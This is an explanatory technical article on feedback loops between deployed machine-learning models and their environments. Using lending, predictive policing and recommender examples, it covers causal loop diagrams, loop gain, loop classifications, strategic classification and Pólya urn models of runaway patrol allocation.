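# Modelling feedback loops between learned models and their environments

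## What a feedback loop between a model and its environment is

A feedback loop between a learned model and its environment occurs when the model's output changes something in the world, and that change affects the model's next inputs or the data for its next version. The environment includes the people, institutions and physical processes outside the software that the model's outputs can affect. Researchers have described such loops in lending, medicine, traffic navigation, online recommendation and policing. In policing, for example, a model that directs patrols to a district also influences where officers will record crime.

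In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast, once published with enough authority, changes what people do and so invalidates itself. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea from there and note that machine learning long left it out, because the standard theory assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the source of its data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the theory of that name, which studies what happens when deploying a model changes the data it must predict.

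### The links of a loop, in a lending example

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its training data are records of past borrowers, each with some features (income, payment history, a credit score) and an outcome (repaid or defaulted). An algorithm fits a function that maps the features to the outcome as closely as it can, and this function is the learned model. The bank deploys the model when it starts running it on new applicants. The model outputs a probability of default for each applicant, and a rule turns that probability into a decision. The bank lends if the probability is below some threshold, and refuses or charges more if it is above. The bank may later retrain the model by fitting it again on newer records.

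*Requirements Engineering for Feedback Loops in Software-Intensive Systems* (Kang and Meira-Góes, 2022) defines a feedback loop as a path in which a system's decisions change its environment and that change influences the system through its input. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for simulating such systems, traces this path through a loan refusal. The model rates an applicant as high risk, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant tries other lenders, each of which makes a formal check on the credit file, and several checks in a row lower the credit score. A credit bureau records all this. When the applicant returns to the first bank, the model takes the lower score as an input, which makes another refusal more likely. The loop needs every one of these steps. If the bank's model ignored credit scores, the refusal would still hurt the applicant, but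 the lower score would not affect the model's later decisions.

Decisions can also change who applies. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) includes a small simulation of a lender whose interest rates put off safe borrowers more than risky ones. Each borrower has a risk score x between 0 and 1 and defaults with probability σ(−1 + 2x), where σ is the logistic function, which gives a range of about 27% to 73%. Each borrower's score and this relation stay fixed, but the mix of applicants changes. One group has scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, and a riskier group averages about 0.71. The riskier group's share rises with the model's single parameter up to a ceiling of 80%, where the average applicant's score is about 0.67.

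Data on real borrowers show some of the links in a feedback loop, but not a complete loop. When a card company cuts a customer's credit limit, the customer's utilisation (the share of the limit in use) rises without any new borrowing. For example, a $900 balance is 30% of a $3,000 limit but 90% of a $1,000 limit. High utilisation tends to lower a credit score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, studied such cuts in a sample of about five million credit records (*New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers*, 2022). Median utilisation on the affected card reached 94% for everyone below the top band of scores. About 67% of the people whose limits were cut had not recently missed a card payment, and median scores in this group fell by 1 to 12 points around the time of the cut. The timing fits a loop, but other financial trouble could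 have caused both the cut and the fall in scores.

FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, reached a milder conclusion on its consumer site, myFICO. Three-quarters of the borrowers whose limits were cut had no visible warning sign on their credit reports. This group had a median score of 760, and lenders had mostly cut the limits on inactive or low-balance accounts, which barely changed the scores. A feedback loop can therefore be complete but too weak to matter. The two conclusions may differ partly because the CFPB's full report, *Credit Card Line Decreases*, looked at each person's highest-balance card.

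### Loops without retraining

In the refusal example, the bank did not change its model, but the model's inputs changed. She and colleagues allow for this in their general scheme, where the developer may leave the model static or retrain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank requires a score of 600 and that each formal check lowers an applicant's score by five points. An applicant with a score of 598 is refused, tries three other lenders, and returns with 583. Under the same rule, the applicant is now 17 points short instead of two.

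Other loops close only through retraining. A bank that charges risky applicants a higher rate makes their payments harder to meet, and some who would have repaid default instead. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, point out that this effect on the outcome forms a loop only if the bank uses the outcome again, for instance as training data. An altered input can affect the next application, but an altered training record has no effect until the model is retrained. Freezing the model therefore stops feedback through training data but not through inputs.

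### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop pushes a change further in the same direction. Kang and Meira-Góes describe a bank run, in which some customers withdraw their money, others see them and panic, and the withdrawals grow. A balancing loop counteracts a change. For example, when a navigation service shows a side road as fast, drivers crowd onto it, the measured travel time rises, and the service stops recommending it.

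Engineers also call reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative". The words refer to the sign of the returning change relative to the original one, not to whether the loop is good or bad. Some authors use them to mean good and bad instead. The textbook chapter *From Models to Systems* calls anti-smoking campaigns, in which people who quit become role models for others, a positive loop and biased policing a negative one. Both are reinforcing, so an engineer would call both positive. Pagan and colleagues found the same mistake in a survey of the fairness literature, where "negative" described a loop in which prison cuts people off from finance and so raises reoffending.

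Reinforcing loops can be useful, and people sometimes build them on purpose. Because balancing loops resist wanted changes as well as unwanted ones, they can be a nuisance. Pagan and colleagues also simulated a beneficial loop in a recommender system, where the recorded interest of one group of users started 0.2 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced new evidence of what those users would click on, and after 50,000 steps the error was close to zero.

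The sign of a loop also doesn't determine whether the system runs out of control. If a reinforcing loop returns half of each change, a fall of 10 points causes a further fall of 5, then 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If it returns more than the full change, the fall keeps growing until something else limits it. A balancing loop can overcorrect. If it returns 1.2 times each change in the opposite direction, the swings get larger with every pass. Pagan and colleagues rightly warn against equating positive feedback with instability and negative feedback with stability, but their remark that positive feedback always destabilises a linear system is too strong, as the halving example shows. They prefer to ask whether the system settles and whether the state it settles in is desirable.

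A self-fulfilling prediction leads to actions that make it come true. For example, a bank expects a borrower to default and charges more, and the extra cost causes the default. A self-negating prediction leads to actions that prevent what it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose model marks a patient as likely to be readmitted, so staff arrange extra follow-up and the patient stays well. The paper treats both as kinds of feedback loop, but a prediction can fulfil or negate itself in a single pass. A borrower who defaults because of the high rate has fulfilled the bank's prediction even if the bank deletes the record the same day, but the loop closes only when the default reaches the model again.

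### Outside shifts, retraining pipelines and gaming

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Many shifts have nothing to do with the model. For example, more borrowers default in a recession, whatever software their bank uses. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the ageing of a hospital's patients, an outside cause, with a triage model that alters when and how patients arrive. A model has induced a shift if the data would not have changed in that way without its deployment. This is often impossible to determine from records alone. The credit-limit cuts in the CFPB's data, for instance, became more common during the Great Recession and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when borrowers' finances were also changing for other reasons. A shift that the model induces completes a feedback loop only when the changed data return to the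 model as input or training data.

Engineers also use "feedback loop" to mean a workflow for retraining a model on data from production. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, a catalogue entry on good practice, recommends software that flags doubtful predictions and unusual inputs, checks the new data, sends them to people for labelling, and starts retraining once enough have accumulated. This workflow can run even if the model has no effect on its environment, as when it forecasts tomorrow's rain. Pagan and colleagues make the same distinction. If new records enter the training set regardless of what the system decided, retraining on them creates no feedback loop of the kind they study.

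However, once a model's decisions have shaped the records, the pipeline becomes the return link, and automating it speeds up the loop. A trigger that fires whenever the data drift will fire whether a recession or the bank's own refusals caused the drift.

Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Pagan and colleagues mention loan applicants who open several credit lines to improve their recorded features, though their ability to repay stays the same. If the bank's model then takes in those features, the gaming becomes part of a feedback loop. Feedback loops can also arise without anyone trying to game the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the navigation case, in which drivers who only want to get home crowd onto the recommended road and make the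 forecast fail. The refused applicant who lowers their own score by making three more applications is not gaming the model either. The difference matters for remedies, because hiding the scoring formula might discourage gaming but would do nothing in either of these cases.

### Direct and hidden loops

The engineering discussion of these loops goes back to a 2014 workshop paper from Google, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues. The next year, Sculley, Holt and colleagues expanded it into the much better-known *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt is the extra work that quick engineering choices create later. Both papers treat feedback loops as a form of it, because a live system that updates over time often ends up influencing its own behaviour, which makes it hard for engineers to predict before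 release what a model will do. Gradual loops are the hardest to notice, and infrequent updates make them more gradual.

In a direct loop, a model influences which data it will be trained on later. This happens when a bank learns about repayment only from the people it chose to lend to. Sculley and colleagues say the theoretically correct solution is to use bandit algorithms, which deliberately try some uncertain options to learn about them. In practice, there are often too many possible actions for these algorithms to handle. Teams can instead add some randomness to the decisions, or keep part of the data free of the model's influence.

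In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the world. Sculley and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In the first, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving either system changes what visitors click, and the clicks are input to both. The systems can also have different owners. In the second example, two investment companies have separate stock-market models, and a bug in one changes that company's trades, which move the prices that the other company's model uses as input. Kang and Meira-Góes describe a similar event that really happened. On May 6, 2010, one firm's sell order led an automated algorithm to trade more shares, other participants sold faster in response, and the US market briefly lost more than a trillion dollars. The crash depended on automated trading, but not necessarily on learned models.

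A hidden loop could also arise in lending. When one bank refuses an applicant, the applicant tries a second bank, whose credit check lowers their credit score. The first bank's model then receives the lower score when the person next applies there. Each bank's own logs would show only that the applicant's score had fallen.

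## Mapping a loop with causal diagrams and pipeline types

To see the loop between these two banks, someone would have to draw the whole path, including the applicant's credit file. The usual way to draw it is a causal loop diagram, which comes from system dynamics. The engineer Jay Forrester started that field in the 1950s, when he studied a supply chain whose inventories and orders kept swinging up and down. The managers had caused the swings themselves by overlooking how their decisions would later affect them, as Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues recount in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020).

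### Drawing the diagram

Drawing a causal diagram starts with choosing variables, each of which should be a quantity that can rise or fall, such as the number of arrests in a district. Martin and colleagues advise including a relevant variable even if no data on it exist, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that it has no effect. An arrow goes from one variable to another wherever a change in the first directly changes the second. The arrow gets a plus sign if the two move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. Any route along the arrows that returns to its starting point is a feedback loop.

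A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. This is because each minus sign reverses the direction of the change, so two cancel out. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025), a mathematical treatment of these diagrams, uses the same fact to search large ones for loops. The arrows of a loop combine into a single arrow from a variable to itself, with a plus sign if the loop is reinforcing and a minus sign if it is balancing.

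Kang and Meira-Góes draw a hypothetical diagram for a system that assigns police patrols using past arrests. It has four variables and five arrows.

| Arrow | Sign | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols → arrests | + | More officers in a district make more arrests there |
| Arrests → patrols | + | The model sends more patrols to districts with many past arrests |
| Arrests → businesses | − | A district that seems crime-ridden discourages business owners |
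| Businesses → economic activity | + | Fewer businesses mean less local trade |
| Economic activity → arrests | − | Economic hardship leads to more crime |

The loop between patrols and arrests has no minus signs and the loop through businesses has two, so both are reinforcing. In the second loop, more arrests drive businesses away, the local economy shrinks, and the resulting hardship leads to more crime and more arrests.

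Software carries out only one of the five arrows, the one from arrests to patrols, which Kang and Meira-Góes draw as a dotted line. The loop through businesses does not contain that arrow, so it could run in a city with no predictive model, and switching the model off would not necessarily stop it. The model can still contribute to this loop, because the patrols it assigns raise the number of arrests.

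The diagram has no variable for crime itself, although the last arrow depends on it. Adding one would allow the diagram to include deterrence, in which more patrols lead to less crime, fewer arrests and then fewer patrols. That loop is balancing because it has one minus sign. Pagan and colleagues describe a model of this kind by D'Amour and colleagues, in which incidents become rarer at sites that inspectors visit and more common at sites they neglect. With deterrence in the diagram, patrols raise arrests by one route and lower them by another, and the signs cannot show which effect is larger.

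### Loop gain

The loop gain, g, is the proportion of a change that returns after one trip around the loop. If every link passes on a fixed proportion of the change it receives, g is the product of those proportions. Suppose 10% more patrols lead to 6% more arrests, and 10% more arrests lead the software to assign 10% more patrols. The gain is then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

In a loop with gain g, an initial change Δ adds up to Δ(1 + g + g² + …), which equals Δ/(1 − g) when g is between −1 and 1. With a gain of 0.5, as in the earlier halving example, the total is twice the initial change. It is ten times the initial change with a gain of 0.9 and twenty times with 0.95, so a small error in estimating a gain close to 1 makes a large difference to the forecast. A balancing loop with a gain of −0.5 shrinks the change to two-thirds. With a gain of 1.1, the sum has no limit. Ten extra arrests return as 11,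 then 12.1, and after 20 trips the total is about 640.

Loops that share a variable have to be analysed together. Suppose the patrol loop has a gain of 0.6 and the business loop a gain of 0.5. The first loop alone would settle at 2.5 times the initial change, and the second alone at twice the initial change. But both pass through arrests, so each extra arrest leads to 1.1 more, and the number of arrests keeps growing.

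A real city would eventually run out of officers to send, which would stop the growth, but perhaps only once most of the patrols were in one district. Kang and Meira-Góes give no strengths for their arrows. They note that control theory, the branch of engineering that designs stable feedback systems, needs a numerical model of this sort, and that it isn't clear how to supply one for many kinds of software.

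### Accumulation and delay

Martin and colleagues draw a lending system with one reinforcing loop and one balancing loop. In the reinforcing loop, a higher average credit score in a group brings its members more loans, which enlarges the pool of borrowers. More borrowers make more payments, and payments raise the average score. In the balancing loop, more borrowers lead to more defaults, and defaults lower the score, which reduces lending and so limits further defaults.

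The balance between the two can differ from group to group. Suppose that repaying for a year adds 30 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 100. In a group where 90% repay, the average change is 27 − 10 = +17 points. Where 70% repay, it is 21 − 30 = −9 points. The first group qualifies for more loans each year and the second for fewer, although the same diagram describes both. Martin and colleagues make the general point that once defaults pull a group's score down, the loop that helped other borrowers build credit works against that group.

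For a more exact description, they convert the drawing into a stock-and-flow diagram. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of current borrowers, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. If people receive loans at rate r, pay them off at rate p and default at rate f, the number of borrowers at time t is

O(t) = O(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) dt.

Flows can depend on stocks. Martin and colleagues set p = O × x/y, where p is the number of people who finish paying each year, O is the number of borrowers, x is the probability of repayment and y is the average length of a loan in years. With 1,000 borrowers and a repayment probability of 0.8, 160 people finish paying each year if loans last five years, but only 100 if they last eight. Longer loans therefore keep more people in the pool, where their monthly payments can continue to raise their scores. Once every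 quantity has a starting value, a computer can simulate the model over time.

Accumulation makes a system slow to respond. If the bank stops lending today, r drops to zero at once, but the pool shrinks only as existing borrowers repay or default.

A delay can change how a loop behaves without changing the sign of any arrow. In a causal loop diagram, two short parallel lines across an arrow mark a delay, and Martin and colleagues put them on the arrow from payments to credit score. Suppose a lender wants 1,000 borrowers and has 1,100. Every quarter it changes the number by the full gap between its target and its latest figures. This loop is balancing whether or not the figures are delayed. If they are current, the lender reaches 1,000 in one quarter and stays there. If they are one quarter old, the number goes 1,100, 1,100, 1,000, 900, 900, 1,000, 1,100, and the cycle repeats forever.

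Stock-and-flow diagrams also show the model's boundary, which they mark with "clouds". New borrowers come from a cloud that stands for an endless supply of applicants, and those who repay or default leave into other clouds and have no further effect. In reality, a person who defaults may apply again with a damaged score. The system dynamics maxim of "challenging the clouds" means questioning these boundaries, and Martin and colleagues want the people whom the system affects to help do it.

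### Unrolling a loop over time

Researchers who estimate causal effects from data usually use a different diagram, the directed acyclic graph. Its arrows have no signs, and no path along them may lead from a variable back to itself. This rule lets researchers calculate each variable from the ones before it. If a credit score depended on a loan decision that depended on the same score, neither could be calculated first, and the equations might have several solutions or none.

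Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, deal with this by giving each variable a time index. Let Xᵏ be a person's credit score at step k, Tᵏ the bank's decision, A the person's demographic group and U the random influences. Then

Tᵏ = f_T(Xᵏ, A, U) and Xᵏ⁺¹ = f_X(Xᵏ, Tᵏ, A, U).

A causal diagram can show a feedback loop without a cycle if each variable has a separate node for each time step. Today's score affects today's decision, and both affect tomorrow's score, so no arrow points back in time. For example, suppose a lender's threshold is 600, and at each step a loan raises a group's score by 10 points and a refusal lowers it by 10. After five steps, a group that starts at 610 will be at 660 and a group that starts at 590 will be at 540, so the gap between them will have grown from 20 points to 120.

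With the longer notation, an analyst can calculate the effect of a different lending rule by replacing the function f_T with the proposed rule, leaving the other equations alone and computing the expected score at the final step. Estimating that score from past records is harder because they contain only the outcomes of the old rule's decisions, so averaging the recorded scores would give a biased estimate.

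Any loop in such a graph depends on the assumptions behind its arrows. Creager and colleagues redraw a well-known lending model by Liu and colleagues in which repayment raises an applicant's score, default lowers it and refusal leaves it unchanged. The model therefore excludes applicants who are refused and then lose points by trying several other lenders. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about refusal may be wrong, since going without a loan can itself cause financial trouble.

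### Loops by the part of the pipeline they affect

Pagan and colleagues classify loops by what the decision changes. They describe automated decision-making as a chain of functions. A sampling function s picks a person from the population, and a function g gives that person's real characteristics, θ. A function r turns θ into recorded features x, and a function t turns θ into an outcome y, such as repayment. The model f predicts the outcome from the features, and a rule h converts the prediction into a decision d. The chain becomes a loop when d alters an earlier part.

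| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system (s) | People from a group with many refusals stop applying | Representation |
| Individual | Real characteristics θ (through g) | A refusal damages the applicant's finances | Historical |
| Feature | Recorded features x (through r) | Repaying a loan raises the credit score | Measurement |
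| Outcome | The outcome y (through t) | A high interest rate causes a default | Measurement |
| Model | The training or validation data, and so f | The bank sees repayment only from people it lent to | Representation |

Representation bias means the data do not match the population the system is used on. Measurement bias means the recorded features or outcomes are worse proxies for the real characteristics in some groups than in others. Historical bias can exist even in accurate data. If past refusals have left a group poorer, a correct record of its income carries the effect of those refusals into the next decision.

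Speech recognition can involve a sampling loop. Home assistants understood non-native speakers less well than native speakers, which could lead non-native speakers to stop using them. The company would then collect even less of their speech, and the next model would serve them worse. Creager and colleagues analyse Hashimoto and colleagues' model of this process and note that overall accuracy can improve as these users leave, because they make up a shrinking part of the average. A company that monitored only average accuracy might mistake the loss of these users for an improvement in the model.

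News recommendation illustrates the difference between individual and feature loops. In an individual loop, the feed changes θ, such as a reader's political opinion. In a feature loop, the feed changes x, for example by recording how long people look at the articles it has shown them, even if no reader's interests change.

The first version of the paper checked these categories against 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions. The published version, reprinted in Baumann's thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), covers 27. All the examples fitted the categories, but most of the papers came from research on fairness, so the fit is weaker evidence about loops in other fields.

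### People who respond on purpose

Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when the people subject to the decisions act strategically to get a better result. The version in Baumann's thesis explains that the word means the person and the decision-maker want different things, and does not imply malice. An adversarial loop can also be any of the types above, and the type matters. A student who studies harder because a college has published its admission rule changes θ, which the college may welcome, while a student who only practises for the entrance test changes x. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge to get the extra follow-up care that the hospital gives to patients it rates as high-risk.

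Strategic classification is the mathematical study of such responses. In the standard model, everyone knows the decision rule, and each person makes the easiest change that gets them accepted, if they can manage it. In the model from *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024), a firm accepts anyone whose weighted sum of features reaches a threshold, but some people misjudge the weights.

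For example, suppose a college gives an exam 80% of the weight and an essay 20%, and admits applicants who score at least 50. An applicant with 40 on the exam and 60 on the essay scores 44, but believes the weights are 60% and 40%, which would give a score of 48. If the effort required for each improvement rises with the square of its size, the easiest way to gain the two points the applicant thinks are needed is to raise the exam mark by 2.3 and the essay mark by 1.5. The applicant then expects to be admitted, but the true score is about 46.

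In user studies by Ebrahimi and colleagues, participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important. The error was larger when the rule had more features or more uneven weights. In the model, a firm can lose as well as benefit when people are bad at gaming its rule. It can lose when qualified applicants fall short and unqualified ones do more than they needed to and get in. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) likewise starts from evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from rational manipulation, and builds its model on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses.

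*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones, much as digital lenders do to set credit limits. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, to learn how hard each one was to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to change than its variability. The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners.

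When participants learned how the rule worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, while that of a model that accounted for how hard it is to fake behaviour fell by about 8%. Researchers made the payments, and the experiment tested the response to a rule but did not follow many rounds of retraining. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that repeated retraining on the manipulated data could converge slowly or not at all. They also found that manipulation improved predictions under some conditions, because the people willing and able to change their behaviour were the ones the model was meant to identify.

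Fybish and Susnjak equate adversarial loops with strategic classification. That fits most of the examples, but people can also target the training data. In algorithmic collective action, a group coordinates its members' actions so that the next model learns a pattern the group wants. Baumann's thesis includes a study with Mendler-Dünner of fans who place a little-known artist's song at chosen points in their playlists. The researchers took a recommendation model used by the streaming service Deezer and retrained it on Spotify playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, this is an adversarial model loop.

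### A simulation of each loop

To compare the types of loop in practice, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that decides whether to recommend one video to each of 1,000 users. A user's true interest θ lies between 0 and 1. The recorded feature x is the share of past relevant recommendations that the user clicked on. A logistic regression predicts interest from x. The platform shows the video if the prediction is above 0.5, and retrains the model after each round. The users belong to two groups, but the model isn't given each user's group. They simulated each loop separately, and in most runs the average interest was 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2.

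In the sampling run, users who did not get the video left the platform. The chance that a newcomer belonged to group 1 equalled that group's current share of users. Group 2 shrank from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps, then stayed at about that size. Pagan and colleagues found it hard to call this loop positive or negative, because the groups started equal in size and there was no initial imbalance to reinforce.

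In the individual run, each decision moved a user's interest towards what the platform had chosen. People who started above 0.5 became more interested, those who started below it lost interest, and the difference between the groups grew. This follows from the assumption that people lose interest in a video the platform doesn't show them.

The feature and model loops reduced bias. In the feature run, the beneficial loop described earlier, new clicks corrected group 2's recorded interest. In the model run, the first model had learned from pure noise and predicted 0.5 for everyone, and afterwards the platform gained data only on users it showed the video to. With retraining, the model's predictions for group 1 soon became accurate. Those for group 2 stayed poor for much longer and improved only because random variation in the recorded feature occasionally lifted a member over the threshold.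 Both results depended on clicks accurately measuring interest.

The outcome run removed that condition. A recommendation raised the probability of a click by 20%, and its absence lowered the probability by 20%. The first model was unbiased, but the retrained ones learned to predict the altered clicks. After about 10,000 steps, the average prediction was roughly 0.2 above true interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2. Testing against recorded clicks would not have revealed this error, because the clicks had shifted with the predictions.

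These runs show what each loop can do under chosen conditions, but they don't measure how often real platforms behave this way. In the sampling run, for example, the users who left were less interested in the only video on offer, and a platform with a second video might have kept them.

### Several loops at once

Lending is a harder test of the classification because all five loops can occur together. Suppose a borrower defaults on a high-interest loan. The high rate helped to cause the default, which creates an outcome loop if the bank later trains its model on it. The default lowers the borrower's credit score, which is a feature loop, and may leave the borrower less able to repay the next loan, which is an individual loop. The bank has a record of the default only because it granted the loan, which is a model loop. If the borrower then stops applying to banks, there is also a sampling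 loop. The categories therefore describe the routes by which a decision feeds back, and a single event can involve all of them.

Separating the routes is still useful, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, if the bank approves a few applicants at random, it gains records it would otherwise lack, which weakens the model loop but does not restore anyone's credit score.

Each loop can also make the other's errors harder to correct. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses a reliable applicant, whose score then falls because other lenders check the credit file. If the bank could see how such people repay elsewhere, the model might learn from retraining that points lost to credit checks are a weak predictor of default. If the score had stayed the same, the bank could have accepted the applicant by lowering its threshold slightly. With both loops, the applicant's score falls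 further below the threshold and the bank never receives the data that would reveal its mistake. Pagan and colleagues expect combined loops to behave in more complex ways, but they simulated each one separately.

Some cases are hard to classify because nobody observes θ directly. A lower credit score, for example, could reflect a real decline in someone's ability to repay or only a worse record of it. Pagan and colleagues admit that researchers often write that a decision changes people's qualifications when they mean only the recorded features. The scheme also follows only one decision-maker, so the loop between two banks needs two pipelines, with the output of each affecting the input of the other. A causal loop diagram can include several decision-makers, but it distinguishes a real change from a change in the records only if someone draws them as separate variables.

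The policing example shows how the two methods work together. The loop between patrols and arrests is a model loop because it works through the records, as police register crime mainly where they patrol. The loop through businesses is an individual loop because it changes how much crime there is, and deterrence is an adversarial individual loop. The original diagram routes all three loops through one variable, arrests. Using separate variables for crime and recorded crime makes it clear that better records could weaken the first loop but would not bring businesses back.

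## Loops in which decisions determine what is observed

The model loops in policing and lending both depend on selective observation, where a decision determines which facts enter the data. Police record crime mainly where they patrol, and a bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants. Selective observation can distort a model even without a loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives two more examples: employers see only the work of people they hire, and data on reoffending cover only released prisoners.

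### Refused loan applicants

Suppose a bank lends whenever the predicted probability of default is below 20%. For one group of applicants with similar features, the model predicts 30%, but the true rate is 10%. The bank refuses them all and gets no new records about them, so retraining leaves the prediction at 30%. If the model instead predicted 10% and the true rate were 30%, the bank would lend to 1,000 of these people, see about 300 defaults and correct the model. Retraining therefore tends to remove the mistakes that favour applicants and preserve the ones that hurt them.

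The records can also make refused applicants look safer than they are. Suppose loan officers interview 1,000 people with low credit scores and approve the 100 who seem most reliable. If 10 of these default, the recorded default rate for low scores is 10%, even if the other 900 would have defaulted at a rate of 25%. A model that has the scores but not the officers' impressions will underestimate the risk of lending to all 1,000. The bank will discover the error through losses once it starts lending to them.

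Missing observations are also harder to detect in crime data than in loan data. An analyst can see that a refused loan has no repayment record, but a street without patrols has a low count of discovered crimes, just as a safe street does.

### The argument for a runaway loop

Predictive policing uses past crime data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The argument that place-based forecasts can set off a runaway loop has three premises:

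1. Police discover crime where they patrol, so decisions about patrols determine where new records come from.
2. The model uses the number of records in a district as a measure of its crime, without adjusting for how much time officers spent there.
3. The department sends more patrols to the districts where the model predicts more crime.

Together, the premises imply the loop between patrols and arrests in the earlier policing diagram. They are not enough to show that a district with too many records will get a growing share of patrols, because other districts produce records too. They also leave out deterrence and reports from the public, which can arrive whether or not an officer is nearby.

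### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues formalised the argument with a Pólya urn, a standard model of processes in which past outcomes make similar outcomes more likely. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, which happens with probability λ, the urn gains another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of the crime and the probability that the officer goes to A next.

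Suppose λ is the same in both districts, but the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones. An accurate model would end up at 50%. Since λ is equal, it cancels out, and the next new ball is red with probability 0.6. The red share then becomes either 7/11 or 6/11, and its average is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected share stays at 0.6. In any single run, the share drifts up or down at first and then settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. The first new ball moves the share by about four or five percentage points, and the thousandth by at most a tenth of a point.

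A's share of the patrols settles at a random value in each run. This value follows a Beta(6, 4) distribution, whose density is proportional to x⁵(1 − x)³, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. B ends up with most of the patrols in about one run in four, and A gets more than 80% of them in about one in twelve. The two districts have equal crime throughout, but the officer's discoveries never correct the initial imbalance.

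A longer history makes this worse. With 600 and 400 balls the mean is still 0.6, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.015, so almost every run stays close to the wrong answer. The result also depends on the rule for sending patrols. If the department always sent them to the district with more records, A would get every patrol from the first day. Real systems that flag only the highest-ranked places are closer to this rule than to a random draw.

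### When the true rates differ

Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime with probability 10% and a visit to B with probability 11%. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would give A 10/21 of them, or 47.6%. If the red share is x, the next new ball is red with probability

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

This is 0.577 when x is 0.6 and 0.476 when x is 0.5. It is below x for every x between 0 and 1, so the red share keeps drifting down. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share tends to zero and that the officer eventually goes only to B.

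That result describes the limit, which the urn approaches so slowly when the rates are this close that no department would run it long enough to see A abandoned. On the average path, the number of red balls grows as the 10/11 power of the number of black balls, so the number of black balls has to grow 2,048-fold (2¹¹) for the ratio of black to red to double.

The loop runs faster if the rates differ more. It also runs faster if the model forgets old records, because the weight of each new record then doesn't shrink as records accumulate. Ensign and colleagues tested an urn model in which each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each round. They used figures for the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 true incidents a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model came to send the officer only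 to the first area, although that area had only 56.7% of the estimated true incidents.

### Correcting for the chance of observation

The department can correct for this by discounting records from places where officers spend more time. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the department discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and only 10% of those discovered in B. In general, the urn gains a red ball with probability x × λ_A × (1 − x) and a black one with probability (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both probabilities contain the factor x(1 − x), so new red and black balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, λ_A to λ_B.

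In the example with 6 and 4 balls and equal rates, the probabilities of adding a red ball and a black ball both start at 0.24λ. Each new ball is equally likely to be either colour, so the share of each colour moves towards 50%. A statistician could instead keep every record and weight it by one over the probability of a patrol in that area, so that a crime in A counts as 1/0.6 = 1.67 and one in B as 1/0.4 = 2.5. Survey researchers call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

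Ensign and colleagues also added reports from residents, which arrive from both districts every day. The table applies their formulas to the two examples.

| Records that enter the urn | A's long-run share, equal rates (start 6 and 4) | A's long-run share, rates of 10% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered crimes only | Random, 60% on average | 0% |
| Discovered and reported crimes, weighted equally | 50% | 46.4% |
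| Discovered crimes only, corrected | 50% | 47.6% |

According to "Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing", reports weaken the runaway effect but don't remove it. In this example, though, A would lose all its patrols without reports, and with them its share is off by only about one percentage point. With the Oakland rates, the busier area would get about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. These results assume that residents report crime at its true rate.

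The correction works only if every district has some chance of being patrolled, because weighting the observations cannot provide information about a district that is never visited. For the same reason, it cannot help with applicants whom the bank always refuses.

### The Oakland simulation

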